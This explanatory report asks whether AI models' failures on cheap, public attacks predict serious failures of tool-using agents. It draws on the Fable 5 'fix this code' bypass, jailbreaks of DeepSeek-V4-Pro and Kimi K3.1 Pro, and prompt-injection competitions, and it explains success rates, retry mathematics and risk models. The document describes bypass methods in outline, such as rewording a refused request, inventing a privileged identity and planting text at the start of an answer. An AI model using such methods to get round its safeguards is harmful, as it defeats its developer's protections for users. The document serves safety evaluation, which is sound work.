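# Do AI failures on trivial attacks predict failures in high-stakes deployments?

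## What counts as a trivial attack, and what is it supposed to predict?

A trivial attack tries to make an AI system misbehave using publicly known tricks, and it requires little money, skill or time. Such attacks still succeed against systems that do expert work in programming, chemistry and biology. Companies are now giving AI systems access to payment accounts, customer records and live infrastructure. A single failure in these high-stakes deployments can cause serious or irreversible loss, so it matters whether failing a trivial attack is evidence of how the system will behave there or only shows that the particular trick works.

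This question was central to a dispute in June 2026. On June 9, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. The underlying model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the company had applied its strongest protections to date. Testers inside and outside the company spent 1,000 hours trying to break them and, CyberScoop reported, found no general way past them. Researchers at Amazon nonetheless got past one of the protections with a three-word request.

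Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to read Amazon's paper, described the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused to review flawed code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code. Repairing a flaw requires finding it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weak spots, as Kahn noted in *‘Fix this code’* (2026). On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off the model, along with the less restricted Claude Mythos 5, for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1.

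The parties largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about what followed from it. Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case. It said that every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, and that a new filter now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms during ordinary coding. Moussouris denied that anyone had bypassed anything. She argued that defenders need a model to repair code, and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. Kahn reported that about 100 security professionals signed a letter against the controls. They understood the government to believe that Fable 5 gave attackers something other models did not, and they disagreed.

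### Agents, jailbreaks and injections

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a code runner or a payment system, over several steps. For example, an agent asked to book a table for four on Friday looks up restaurants, fills in a booking form and adds the reservation to the calendar.

Safeguards are measures a developer takes to stop misuse of a model, such as training the model to refuse requests and using filters to check its inputs and outputs. For example, a homework tutor has a safeguard if it explains long division but withholds the finished answers.

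A jailbreak is an input, written by the user, that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a pupil who gets the answers from an AI tutor by posing as the teacher has jailbroken it. Some jailbreaks work once, on one question, while others are universal. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares universal jailbreaks to a recipe that repeatedly brings out harmful and accurate information. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, count a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

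Prompt injection means instructions that take over an agent and make it break its operator's rules. In the direct form, the attacker types them to the agent. For example, a passenger tells an airline's chat agent that head office has abolished baggage fees, and the agent waives the fee. The wording may look just like a jailbreak, but a jailbreak breaks the developer's rules rather than the operator's.

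In the indirect form, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, tested a harmless version on AI graders by planting notes in the papers being graded. Across roughly 40,000 gradings, the notes had a negligible effect on most frontier models. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception when a wordy note appeared at the beginning or middle of a longer paper, and older, smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were highly susceptible. When an agent can take actions, an attack may succeed without its user noticing. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, describes a competition that tested this possibility with more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

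### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. If a passenger's story gets a free suitcase in 3 of 100 attempts, its success rate is 3%.

An attack success rate depends heavily on what the researchers count as an attempt. For the 2025 report *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute let almost 2,000 people attack agents built on 22 models. About 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. Counted by user session, the average rate was 12.7% (5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones). The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them against 19 models. One try produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten tries produced nearly all of them in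 most models.

So a single project yields figures from 3% to nearly 100%, all of them correct. Other projects measure success differently. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) counts a success if any of up to 25 tries works. The Jailbreak benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons reports how far a system's ordinary safety grade drops under widely known public attacks. Without the number of tries, a percentage is almost meaningless as a measure of how easy an attack was.

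### Grading attacks by cost

Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak would cost an attacker between tens of dollars and more than $14,000, depending on the model. These estimates measure how hard it is to find a working attack for someone who already has the team's software. A beginner would first have to build or obtain the tools.

A simpler measure of triviality is the time an attack takes. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every direct harmful request, but three kinds of attack succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every field tested. The first reused a public jailbreak and took about 15 minutes. The second invented a privileged identity for the user and took about 45 minutes. The third planted text at the start of the model's answer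 and took about 150 minutes. The two longer attacks also required control of the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and the third required control of the answer itself. Someone using a chat app often has neither kind of control, while a programmer paying for direct access may have both. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported the same weakness in another model in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. One short, fixed text raised that model's compliance with harmful requests from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%.

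Skill is harder to grade, partly because a person may know a great deal about breaking into networks and little about prompting a language model, or the reverse. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), therefore scores what the attacker gains separately from how much effort the technique takes and how easily an outsider could obtain it. Some attacks may need very little skill. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* reports research suggesting that models may yield to many of the persuasion tactics that work on people.

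The skill an attack requires also depends on the target. Panfilov and colleagues had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings and found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If the pattern holds for people, a trick that works easily today may fail against a later, more capable model. But attackers can use a capable open model to help them, so the trend does not clearly favour defenders.

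The number of tries matters because it separates sending a fixed text from searching for one that works. Timm and colleagues call an attack static if the attacker prepares it in advance and sends it without adjusting it to the target's responses. A dynamic attack queries the live target repeatedly and adjusts to its responses, which takes far more effort. This distinction suits software better than people, because someone who rewords a question after a refusal has technically adapted to the target, but with little effort. A reasonable definition of a trivial attack allows a handful of such rewordings and excludes a sustained search.

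| Kind of attack | What the attacker needs | Example | Trivial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rewording | Minutes and ordinary language | The repair request to Fable 5 | Yes |
| Public trick, unchanged | About 15 minutes | The old jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues reused | Yes |
| Public tricks, adapted or combined at random | A few hours, or a small budget for automated trials | The random search by Timm and colleagues | Yes, at the upper edge |
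| Expert combination | Experience of which tricks work together | The 500 attacks one specialist designed for Timm and colleagues | No |
| Sustained search | Many queries, with feedback from the live target | The dynamic methods that Timm and colleagues set aside | No |

Random search counts as a trivial attack, though a borderline one, because its building blocks are public and running it takes no judgement. Timm and colleagues used 67 building blocks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Most were adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. A person could find some of them in about fifteen minutes with a web search, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a shorter account of the same work. An attack is no longer trivial if it needs an expert to choose among the building blocks, even if it costs pennies to send.

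An attack can also move down the table once it is public. The person who devised the public jailbreak may have worked on it for weeks, but the next person needed 15 minutes. "Trivial" therefore describes an attack at a given date. It also doesn't describe how much damage the attack can do. Under Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools rates 0, however easy it is.

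### Three things a failure might predict

Suppose an office uses an agent to pay its bills, and a clerk discovers that telling the agent a silly story makes it ignore one of its rules. The office manager could have several different worries.

One prediction is that if an easy attack works, a professional fraudster would succeed too. Anyone who can carry out a hard attack can also carry out an easy one, so the claim worth testing is whether the weakness remains once someone has blocked the easy route. A system that resists easy attacks may still fail against harder ones. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. He thought training against such attacks appeared to make them much harder to carry out, but he still advised against any deployment where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated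 attacker might get through.

The manager might instead worry that the agent will do something harmful with its tools, such as paying a forged invoice. Much of the evidence on trivial attacks comes from conversation alone. Timm and colleagues, for instance, sent their attacks as chat messages and scored the text replies; the models had no tools and carried out no tasks. Inferring what an agent will do from what a model writes requires separate evidence.

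The agent might also pay a legitimate invoice twice with no attacker involved. That would be a failure of reliability, which is how consistently, predictably and harmlessly a system does legitimate work, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Testing the agent with a clerk's trick could help the manager predict fraud without helping predict double payments.

### Model, product or developer

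It also matters whether the prediction is about a model alone or a system that includes its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. When Fable 5's filters block a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Amazon's researchers had found a gap in this system, and Anthropic closed it by training a new filter. Fable 5's customers buy the whole system. A company that builds its own agent on a model, with other filters or none, cannot assume that either the failure or the repair applies to its agent.

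Published rankings don't clearly separate models from the products built on them. The models that Timm and colleagues compared all run on their providers' own servers, where providers usually add defences beyond the model's training, so the ranking largely compares products. Models with downloadable weights are different again, because a developer cannot recall or repair copies that other people already hold.

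A failure may also be evidence about the developer. The 15-minute jailbreak of DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been posted on social media for the previous version, V3.2, and it worked on the new model unchanged. DeepSeek had therefore released V4-Pro without fixing a publicly known weakness, which is evidence about how the company tests its releases, and so perhaps about its next model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition that found similar patterns of weakness in models from the same provider. How quickly a developer fixes a failure is also evidence. Anthropic had its new filter ready within about two and a half weeks of the government's order, though under unusual pressure.

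### The two positions

According to the weakest-link argument, a system is only as safe as its easiest point of failure, because an attacker will choose that point. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* applies this to the whole market, arguing that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest frontier model that attackers can access.

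On the patchable-bug view, trivial failures are separate surface defects that developers can fix, and they reveal little about the rest of the system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Timm and colleagues also argue that weaknesses that cheap automated testing can find are easy to patch.

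Some writers accept part of each view. The think tank CNAS (2026) holds that the boundary a model learns between permitted and forbidden requests will always be exploitable somewhere, but that developers can harden their defences enough to keep attacks to a minimum.

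## What would make a small failure a sign of a large one?

The weakest-link argument and the patchable-bug view rest on different claims about causes. If every trivial failure has a separate cause, a failed test is weak evidence about the rest of the system. A small failure is a warning of a large one only if both come from the same weakness or the small one helps cause the large one.

### Common causes and direct paths

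A small failure can be a sign of a large one if they have a common cause, meaning a single weakness that produces both. For example, a leaking roof stains a bedroom ceiling and also rots a beam, which gives way a year later. The stain didn't damage the beam, but anyone who understood that it came from a leak had a year's warning that the beam might fail.

A small failure can be a sign of a large one when both have the same cause. If an agent that pays bills can't reliably separate its operator's instructions from other text it reads, a joke hidden in one invoice could make it write like a pirate, and a fraudster's note in another could make it change a supplier's bank details. The common cause can also lie with the developer. A company that releases a model without trying well-known jailbreaks on it may also have skipped checks on how the agent uses a payment tool, even if the two faults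 share no code.

On a direct causal path, the small failure is a step towards the large one. For example, if a silly story makes an agent ignore its spending limit, a fraudster can tell the same story to get a forged invoice paid. The agent doesn't need to have a deeper weakness for this to happen, but it does need access to the money, the fraudster needs a way to reach it, and nobody else can be checking the payments.

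A developer who patches one trick may have made the system safer or may only have hidden evidence of a larger problem. If an attacker could use the same trick to cause serious harm, the patch blocks that route, much as latching a window stops a burglar from coming in through it. But if the trick works because of a deeper flaw, the patch can leave that flaw in place and make it harder to notice, like painting over a ceiling stain without fixing the leak.

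Sometimes a small failure has no connection to a large one. Suppose users talk a bank's chatbot into swearing, and the bank later loses money because a different agent misread a currency. Anyone reviewing the loss will find the swearing on record and may mistake it for an ignored warning. This error is especially likely if nearly every chatbot swears when users push it.

### What a failed test is worth

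In the prompt injection competition that Dziemian described, at least one attack succeeded against each of 13 models. Knowing whether a model has ever been hijacked therefore can't help a buyer choose among them. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent at all may still find it useful to know that none of the 13 is immune.

Most tests are less extreme, but the same problem weakens them. Suppose 20 products undergo a trivial-attack test before release, and 5 of them later have a serious incident.

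| Test result | Serious incident | No serious incident | Total | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 4 | 9 | 13 | 31% |
| Passed | 1 | 6 | 7 | 14% |
| All products | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25% |

Four of the five dangerous products failed the test, but so did 9 of the 15 harmless ones. A buyer who knows nothing about a product should put its chance of a serious incident at 25%. A failure raises that estimate only to 31%, while a pass lowers it to 14%. The pass is more informative here because it is the rarer result.

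A failure multiplies the odds of an incident by about 1.3, because dangerous products fail 80% of the time and harmless ones 60%. This raises the odds from 1:3 to 4:9. If all 20 products had failed, the multiplier would have been 1 and the probability of an incident would have stayed at 25%. If only 3 of the 15 harmless products had failed, a failure would have meant a 57% chance of an incident (4 of the 7 products that failed).

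The multiplier applies to the risk the buyer started with. If serious incidents affected 1 product in 100 instead of 1 in 4, failing the same test would raise the risk from 1% to about 1.3%. The evidence in the example also depends heavily on a single product. If one of the four dangerous products that failed had passed instead, 3 of the 12 products that failed and 2 of the 8 that passed would have had an incident. Both rates are 25%, so the test would have appeared to have no predictive value.

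When every model fails a test, the number of tries or the amount of money an attacker needs may still separate them. The cost estimates by Timm and colleagues, for instance, differ widely between models. These differences may or may not track serious incidents, and checking that means comparing scores for both across many models.

### Comparing two rankings

Rank correlation is the usual tool for that comparison. It is a number from −1 to +1 that shows how far two tests put the same models in the same order: +1 means identical orders, −1 means reversed orders, and 0 means no consistent relation. With n models and no ties, the common formula (Spearman's) is

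rank correlation = 1 − 6 × S / (n × (n² − 1)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on an attack test, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on a test of safe behaviour as agents. Four models have moved by one place, so S is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

A high rank correlation between two tests does not mean that any of the models is safe, because the tests can rank the models identically even when the best one loses a customer's money every week.

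It can also be high for an uninteresting reason. More capable models tend to do better on many tests at once, so two tests may agree only because both partly measure general capability. Researchers can adjust for this by asking whether models that do better on the attack test than their capability would suggest also do better on the other one. If r is the raw correlation between the two tests, and a and b are their correlations with capability, then

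adjusted correlation = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²)).

Suppose the two tests correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.7 with capability. Adjusting for capability reduces the correlation between the tests to about 0.02, so capability accounts for almost all of the link. Adjustment can also reveal a hidden link. If capability correlates at 0.6 with resisting attacks but at −0.6 with behaving safely with tools, a raw correlation of 0 between the tests rises to about 0.56 after adjustment.

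Whether to use the raw or the adjusted correlation depends on the purpose. A buyer who only wants to pick the safer of two products can use the raw correlation, whatever produced it. Someone who wants to know whether an attack test adds information beyond an ordinary capability score needs the correlation adjusted for capability. But if capability makes models safer, it is a common cause, and adjusting for it removes a real connection.

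Either figure is unreliable when it is based on few models. The competitions described earlier covered 13 and 22, and correlations between AI benchmarks can rest on about that many. If two tests have no true link, a panel of 18 models will still produce a correlation between about −0.47 and +0.47 by chance in 95 cases out of 100. A reported correlation of 0.4 from 18 models is therefore compatible with no link. A reported 0.5 falls just outside that range, but the true value could plausibly be anything from about 0.04 to 0.78. Narrowing the range expected by chance to ±0.2 takes nearly 100 models.

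In practice the problem is usually worse. Models from one company share training methods and often filters, so 18 models from five companies carry less information than 18 unrelated ones. Researchers may also compare one attack test with several outcomes. If the test has no true link to any of ten independent outcomes, there is still a 40% chance that at least one correlation will fall outside the band.

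A weak correlation in a small panel is equally poor evidence that no link exists. There are so few frontier models to compare that it helps to look at fields where people have had longer to find out whether small failures predict large ones.

### Minor accidents and the Texas City refinery

The best-known claim of this kind comes from H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Heinrich estimated that out of 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor one and 1 causes a major one. In a chart in the first edition, he added that the 330 accidents "all have the same cause" (Manuele, 2011, *Reviewing Heinrich*). Many safety managers came to believe that reducing the number of small accidents would reduce serious injuries in proportion.

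Manuele, a safety engineer, tried to find Heinrich's data and failed. The sentence about a single cause disappeared after the first edition. Heinrich called the 330 accidents "similar" in the second edition and added in the third that they involved the same person, but he mentioned no new research. He defined a "major injury" as any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, so a broken finger could count, and the ratio never described the step from bruises to deaths. One ratio also can't fit every hazard. Manuele gives the example of a builder on the tenth floor who backs into an unguarded opening. Heinrich's figures would give him ten chances in eleven of escaping unhurt.

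Manuele also cites American workers' compensation claims from 1999 and 2003. Claims under $2,000 fell the most. Claims between $10,000 and $50,000 fell about a third as much, and those above $50,000 about a fifth as much. This is good evidence against a proportional fall but weaker evidence against any shared cause, since the expensive claims fell too.

The ratio of small to large accidents can't show whether they have the same causes. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) makes this point and compares the causes directly. Wright sorted 240 incidents at one British railway company into injuries and deaths, damage, and near misses, and assigned them 750 causal factors of 21 kinds. Only three kinds differed significantly with severity: training, procedures, and errors from lack of knowledge. Wright called this qualified support for a common cause. The support is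 fairly modest because 240 incidents split three ways could be too few to reveal real differences, and because management reports and voluntary reports may not record causes the same way.

Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, compared accidents and near misses on Dutch railways in which a train had passed a signal at danger, and found the same patterns of causes in both. One would most expect a common cause in such cases, because a near miss and a collision can both begin with a train passing a red signal, and the outcome may depend on whether another train is in its path. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, use a looser version of the idea for aviation, in which similar networks of factors may contribute to near misses and accidents.

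The accident at BP's Texas City refinery on March 23, 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170, shows what can happen when a company counts the wrong kind of small failure. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), often called the Baker Panel, examined safety management at BP's five American refineries. It distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and the fires and explosions they can cause.

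BP had reduced its injury rates and mainly used those rates to judge process safety too. The Panel concluded that this reliance, together with a poor understanding of process safety, had "created a false sense of confidence". The fall in injury rates was real, but personal accidents, such as slipping on stairs, and process accidents, such as the failure of a corroded pipe, had largely separate immediate causes, so measures that prevented the first kind did not prevent the second.

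More relevant warnings were available. The Baker Panel found overdue equipment inspections, recurring audit findings, and a tolerance of serious departures from safe practice at all five refineries. It thought BP could have identified many of these deficiencies from earlier process incidents, including some at Grangemouth in Scotland in 2000. BP tracked some of the relevant data but apparently did not understand or accept what they indicated. So there were common causes in how BP ran its refineries, and they showed up more in small process failures than in injury rates. The Panel's charter kept it from determining why the 2005 accident happened, so its findings are about how BP measured danger. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which did investigate the accident, called on BP to adopt new safety indicators.

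A low attack success rate could mislead an AI company in the same way. If its developers train a model against published jailbreaks, the rate will fall, but the way the model handles a payment system may not change. Manuele makes one exception, which is that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when they involve a high-energy source, such as powered vehicles or electrical contacts. This exception carries over well to AI, where the nearest equivalent is a trivial attack on an agent that has real tools. If an injection can make an agent send a colleague a harmless email, a stranger can control the agent's outgoing mail.

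### Forecasting breaches from outside

Network security offers a more encouraging precedent. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to forecast which organisations would suffer a security incident, using only what an outsider could observe. They collected 258 measurements for each organisation. Five covered visible misconfiguration, such as websites whose security certificates browsers would not trust. Most of the others tracked how many of the organisation's internet addresses appeared on public blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning other networks.

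The team trained a statistical classifier on earlier incidents and tested it on later ones, using more than 1,000 reports from 2013 and 2014. It flagged about 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest. It forecast incidents up to a year ahead roughly as well as one month ahead.

Liu and colleagues explain the result by a common cause. A bad certificate is a sign that the organisation lacks the policies and tools to notice such mistakes, and this lack also makes a breach more likely, even if an intruder can't use the certificate itself. Misconfiguration was the most important category of evidence when the classifier used all the categories together, but the worst predictor of those compared when used alone. The best single category described how an organisation's blacklist record changed over time, measured by how long bad periods lasted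 and how often they returned. How quickly an organisation fixed its problems seems to have been a better predictor than how many it had on a given day.

A trivial failure is probably best treated as one of several clues about a developer. A jailbreak that works on launch day is weak evidence by itself. It is more worrying if the same trick also worked on the previous version, as it did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

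The forecasts are less impressive given how rare incidents are. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 organisations have an incident. The classifier would flag 90 of those 100, but also 990 of the other 9,900, so only about 1 in 12 flagged organisations would have an incident. In the team's data, known victims made up far less than 1% of organisations, so a forecast that nobody would have an incident would have been over 99% accurate. An insurer could still make good use of knowing that flagged organisations have about eight times the average risk, but a customer who treated every flag as a prediction of disaster would nearly always be wrong.

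The incident records are also incomplete. Many organisations never report a breach, so some of those counted as non-victims had probably been breached. A slightly different cut-off would also have changed the result for the five largest breaches of 2014. At 0.85, the method would have flagged four of them, including Home Depot, which scored 0.85, but missed Target, which scored 0.84.

### Artificial and natural disturbances in images

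Image recognition had far more models to compare. By 2020, researchers had spent years testing image classifiers with artificial disturbances such as added noise, blur, simulated fog, or tiny pixel changes chosen to cause a mistake. They hoped that a classifier that coped with these would also cope with ordinary variation in real photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) checked this with 204 models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The models are old and only labelled pictures, so the study is useful here mainly as a historical example of artificial tests failing to show how well models would handle ordinary variation.

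Taori and colleagues first had to account for general accuracy. If one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on new photographs, and another scores 90% and 76%, the second does better on the new photographs but loses 14 points rather than 5. The researchers therefore calculated how well an ordinary model with the same standard score would do on the new photographs, and subtracted that from each model's actual score. They called the difference effective robustness.

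Adjusting for the standard score made a great difference, because among ordinary models that score predicted accuracy on one newly collected set of photographs almost perfectly. After the adjustment, robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness on that set. For deliberately chosen pixel changes, the correlation was −0.05. The 0.24 is probably more than chance, since it rests on many more models than the 18 in the example above, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models. The qualities that helped a classifier cope with artificial damage were therefore mostly separate from those that helped it cope with new photographs.

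Robustness sometimes carried over, mainly where the two disturbances were alike. Models trained to resist tiny pixel changes also gave steadier answers across neighbouring video frames, which look almost the same to a person. On two sets of video frames, their accuracy was higher than expected by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points. But the training lowered their overall accuracy. Among models of one common design, those with the training scored lower on the difficult frames than those without it, by an average of 8.5 points on one set and 0.7 on the other. Training on much larger and more varied collections of pictures helped with several natural variations, but not reliably, since one model trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

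Taori and colleagues also tested models on photographs that other researchers had collected because one particular classifier got them wrong. Models weaker than that classifier scored near chance, so the test could hardly distinguish between them. Stronger models improved on it very quickly. A set of attacks chosen because they beat this year's AI models may likewise rank weaker models poorly and soon become easy.

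Robustness to some disturbances, such as changes in brightness and certain kinds of blur, predicted robustness to natural variation better than the average across disturbances did. But training models on brightness changes or blur did not make them substantially more robust on the new photographs. A test that predicts fairly well can stop doing so once developers train models to improve their scores on it.

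## Does the weakest point decide how safe the whole system is?

If the weakest-link argument is right, it hardly matters how well one test predicts another, because an attacker with one trick that works doesn't need the agent to fall for any others.

The argument that the weakest point decides a system's safety has four premises: attackers choose the easiest attack, they can try again after a failure, they can switch to a weaker model, and one success can be enough to do serious harm. Where all four hold, a trivial attack that works can lead directly to a large loss. In many deployments, at least one premise is false.

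### Choosing the easiest path

The idea that the weakest point decides a system's safety is an old one in computer security. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, quotes a textbook's "Principle of Easiest Penetration", the principle that defenders should expect an intruder to use any available way in. Whether the easiest way in decides the outcome depends on how the parts of the system fit together. Varian's economic analysis, *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three cases using a city's defences. In the "total effort" case, safety depends on the wall's overall strength, so every builder's work counts. In the "weakest link" case, the wall varies in height and only its lowest point counts. In the "best shot" case, the city has several walls and only the highest counts.

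An agent that reads emails, web pages and attached files is like the wall of varying height, because an attacker needs only one of these ways in. In such a system, extra care helps only if the least careful contributor matches it. Varian concludes that weakest-link systems become less reliable as contributors join, because it becomes likelier that one of them finds care burdensome. This is a worry for agents that rely on tools from many suppliers. ASD's ACSC (2026), in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, warns that every component of an agent gives attackers another possible way in. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote this guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

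The same model can be much easier to attack in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. A company that uses the model in both settings should expect attackers to prefer the graphical interface.

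Attackers can exploit the weakest agent in a system only if they can reach it. An outsider has to know or guess that the agent exists and get text in front of it. If the agent reads only files its own company's staff wrote, a trick that works on it may be useful only to an insider.

### Trying again

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects any other. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

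1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 5%, an attacker has about a 40% chance of success after 10 tries and a 99% chance after 100. Cutting p to 0.5% means the attacker needs about 100 tries to reach the same 40%. That helps if each try costs money or risks discovery, but makes little difference if tries are free.

The formula fails when tries are not independent. Suppose a test contains 100 scenarios, each with its own task and planted instruction, and the attack works every time in five of them and never in the rest. The attack then succeeds in 5% of scenarios, whether each is tried once or 100 times.

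Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction for agents that fail without any attacker. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its operator can identify and work around them, which is impossible if it fails on different tasks each time. But an attacker who finds a fixed weakness can rely on it completely. An attacker who instead tries ten different scenarios from the 100 has roughly a 40% chance of hitting at least one of the five bad ones. So the formula is about right for an attacker who keeps changing the attack, but badly wrong for one who repeats it.

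Real systems seem to fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older Anthropic model against strong injections chosen by Gray Swan. The table compares these results with the formula and with a simple mixture, in which attacks succeed on 7.5% of tries in 63% of scenarios and never succeed in the other 37%.

| Tries | Measured success | Formula for independent tries | Mixture |
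|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The mixture fits much better, but three figures are too few to show that it is correct. Attacks on the remaining 37% of scenarios might succeed once in 10,000 tries, in which case a patient attacker would eventually break some of those too. Panfilov and colleagues cite research in which jailbreak success followed a power law in the number of attempts, approaching certainty much more slowly than the formula predicts. They also cite a derivation showing how such a curve can arise when each problem follows the formula but some are much harder than others.

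The gap was even wider for Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface. The formula predicts that a single-try success rate of 17.8% will rise to 79% after eight tries, but the measured rate took 200 tries to reach 78.6%. A buyer therefore can't use the single-try rate to work out the risk from a persistent attacker, and needs the developer to publish the rate over repeated tries as well. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026, only Anthropic's gave success rates over repeated tries.

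Tries also affect one another because people learn from them. An attacker who sees a refusal can change the wording, which raises p. A defender who notices a failed attempt can block the attacker. If each failure leads to a permanent block with probability c, an attacker with unlimited patience eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × c).

With p = 5% and c = 20%, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is about 21%, instead of near certainty. Blocking works only if the defender notices failed attacks and the attacker can't return under another name. It is harder when the attacker has hidden instructions on a public web page, because there is no account to close.

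### Switching models and needing only one success

Whether an attacker can switch models depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants help writing malicious software can use any capable model, which is why *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* treats the weakest accessible frontier model as a risk to everyone. But taking money from a particular company requires getting past the agent that company uses.

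Attackers can also switch the model they use to write attacks. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were better attackers, with average success rising almost linearly with general capability. A product that hasn't changed since January may therefore be easier to break in June, if even one attacker has switched to a better open model released since then.

The component that is easiest to fool isn't necessarily the one that can do the most harm once fooled. Some products, such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, hand blocked requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 5 with this fallback behaved slightly worse on some measures than Opus 5 alone, but still considered the combination safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

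One successful attack is enough to leak a secret or delete a database that has no backup, but it is often not enough for theft. Herley points out that a stolen bank password is hard to turn into money, because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover fraud. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", often people who don't know they are helping, to receive a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible route. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before the bank starts reversing them, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does.

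### From a fooled model to a loss

The same gap between access and loss exists for AI agents. For an attack to cause serious harm, someone has to attack the system, the attack has to work, the agent has to have permissions that allow the damage, and nothing must stop or reverse it. An attack success rate measures only whether the attack works. The expected yearly loss is

attacks per year × share that work × share of those in which the agent can do the damage × share of those that nobody stops or reverses × loss each time.

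Suppose two companies use the same model to handle invoices. At one company, the agent can only read invoices and summarise them for a clerk, who makes the payments. At the other, the agent pays suppliers itself. Fraudsters plant instructions in 100 invoices a year at each company, and 5% of the instructions work. The reading agent can cause a false payment only by misleading the clerk, which happens in 2% of successful attacks. These figures are invented for illustration.

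| Step | Reading agent | Paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks that work | 5% | 5% |
| Of those, attacks that lead to a false payment | 2% | 100% |
| Of those, payments that nobody stops or recovers | 50% | 50% |
| Loss per payment | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $1,000 | $50,000 |

The two companies have the same attack success rate, but the second company's expected losses are 50 times higher. If the attacks are independent, the chance of losing money at least once in the year is about 5% for the first company and 92% for the second. The true gap is probably wider, because fraudsters who can tell the companies apart will send more of their invoices to the one whose agent can pay.

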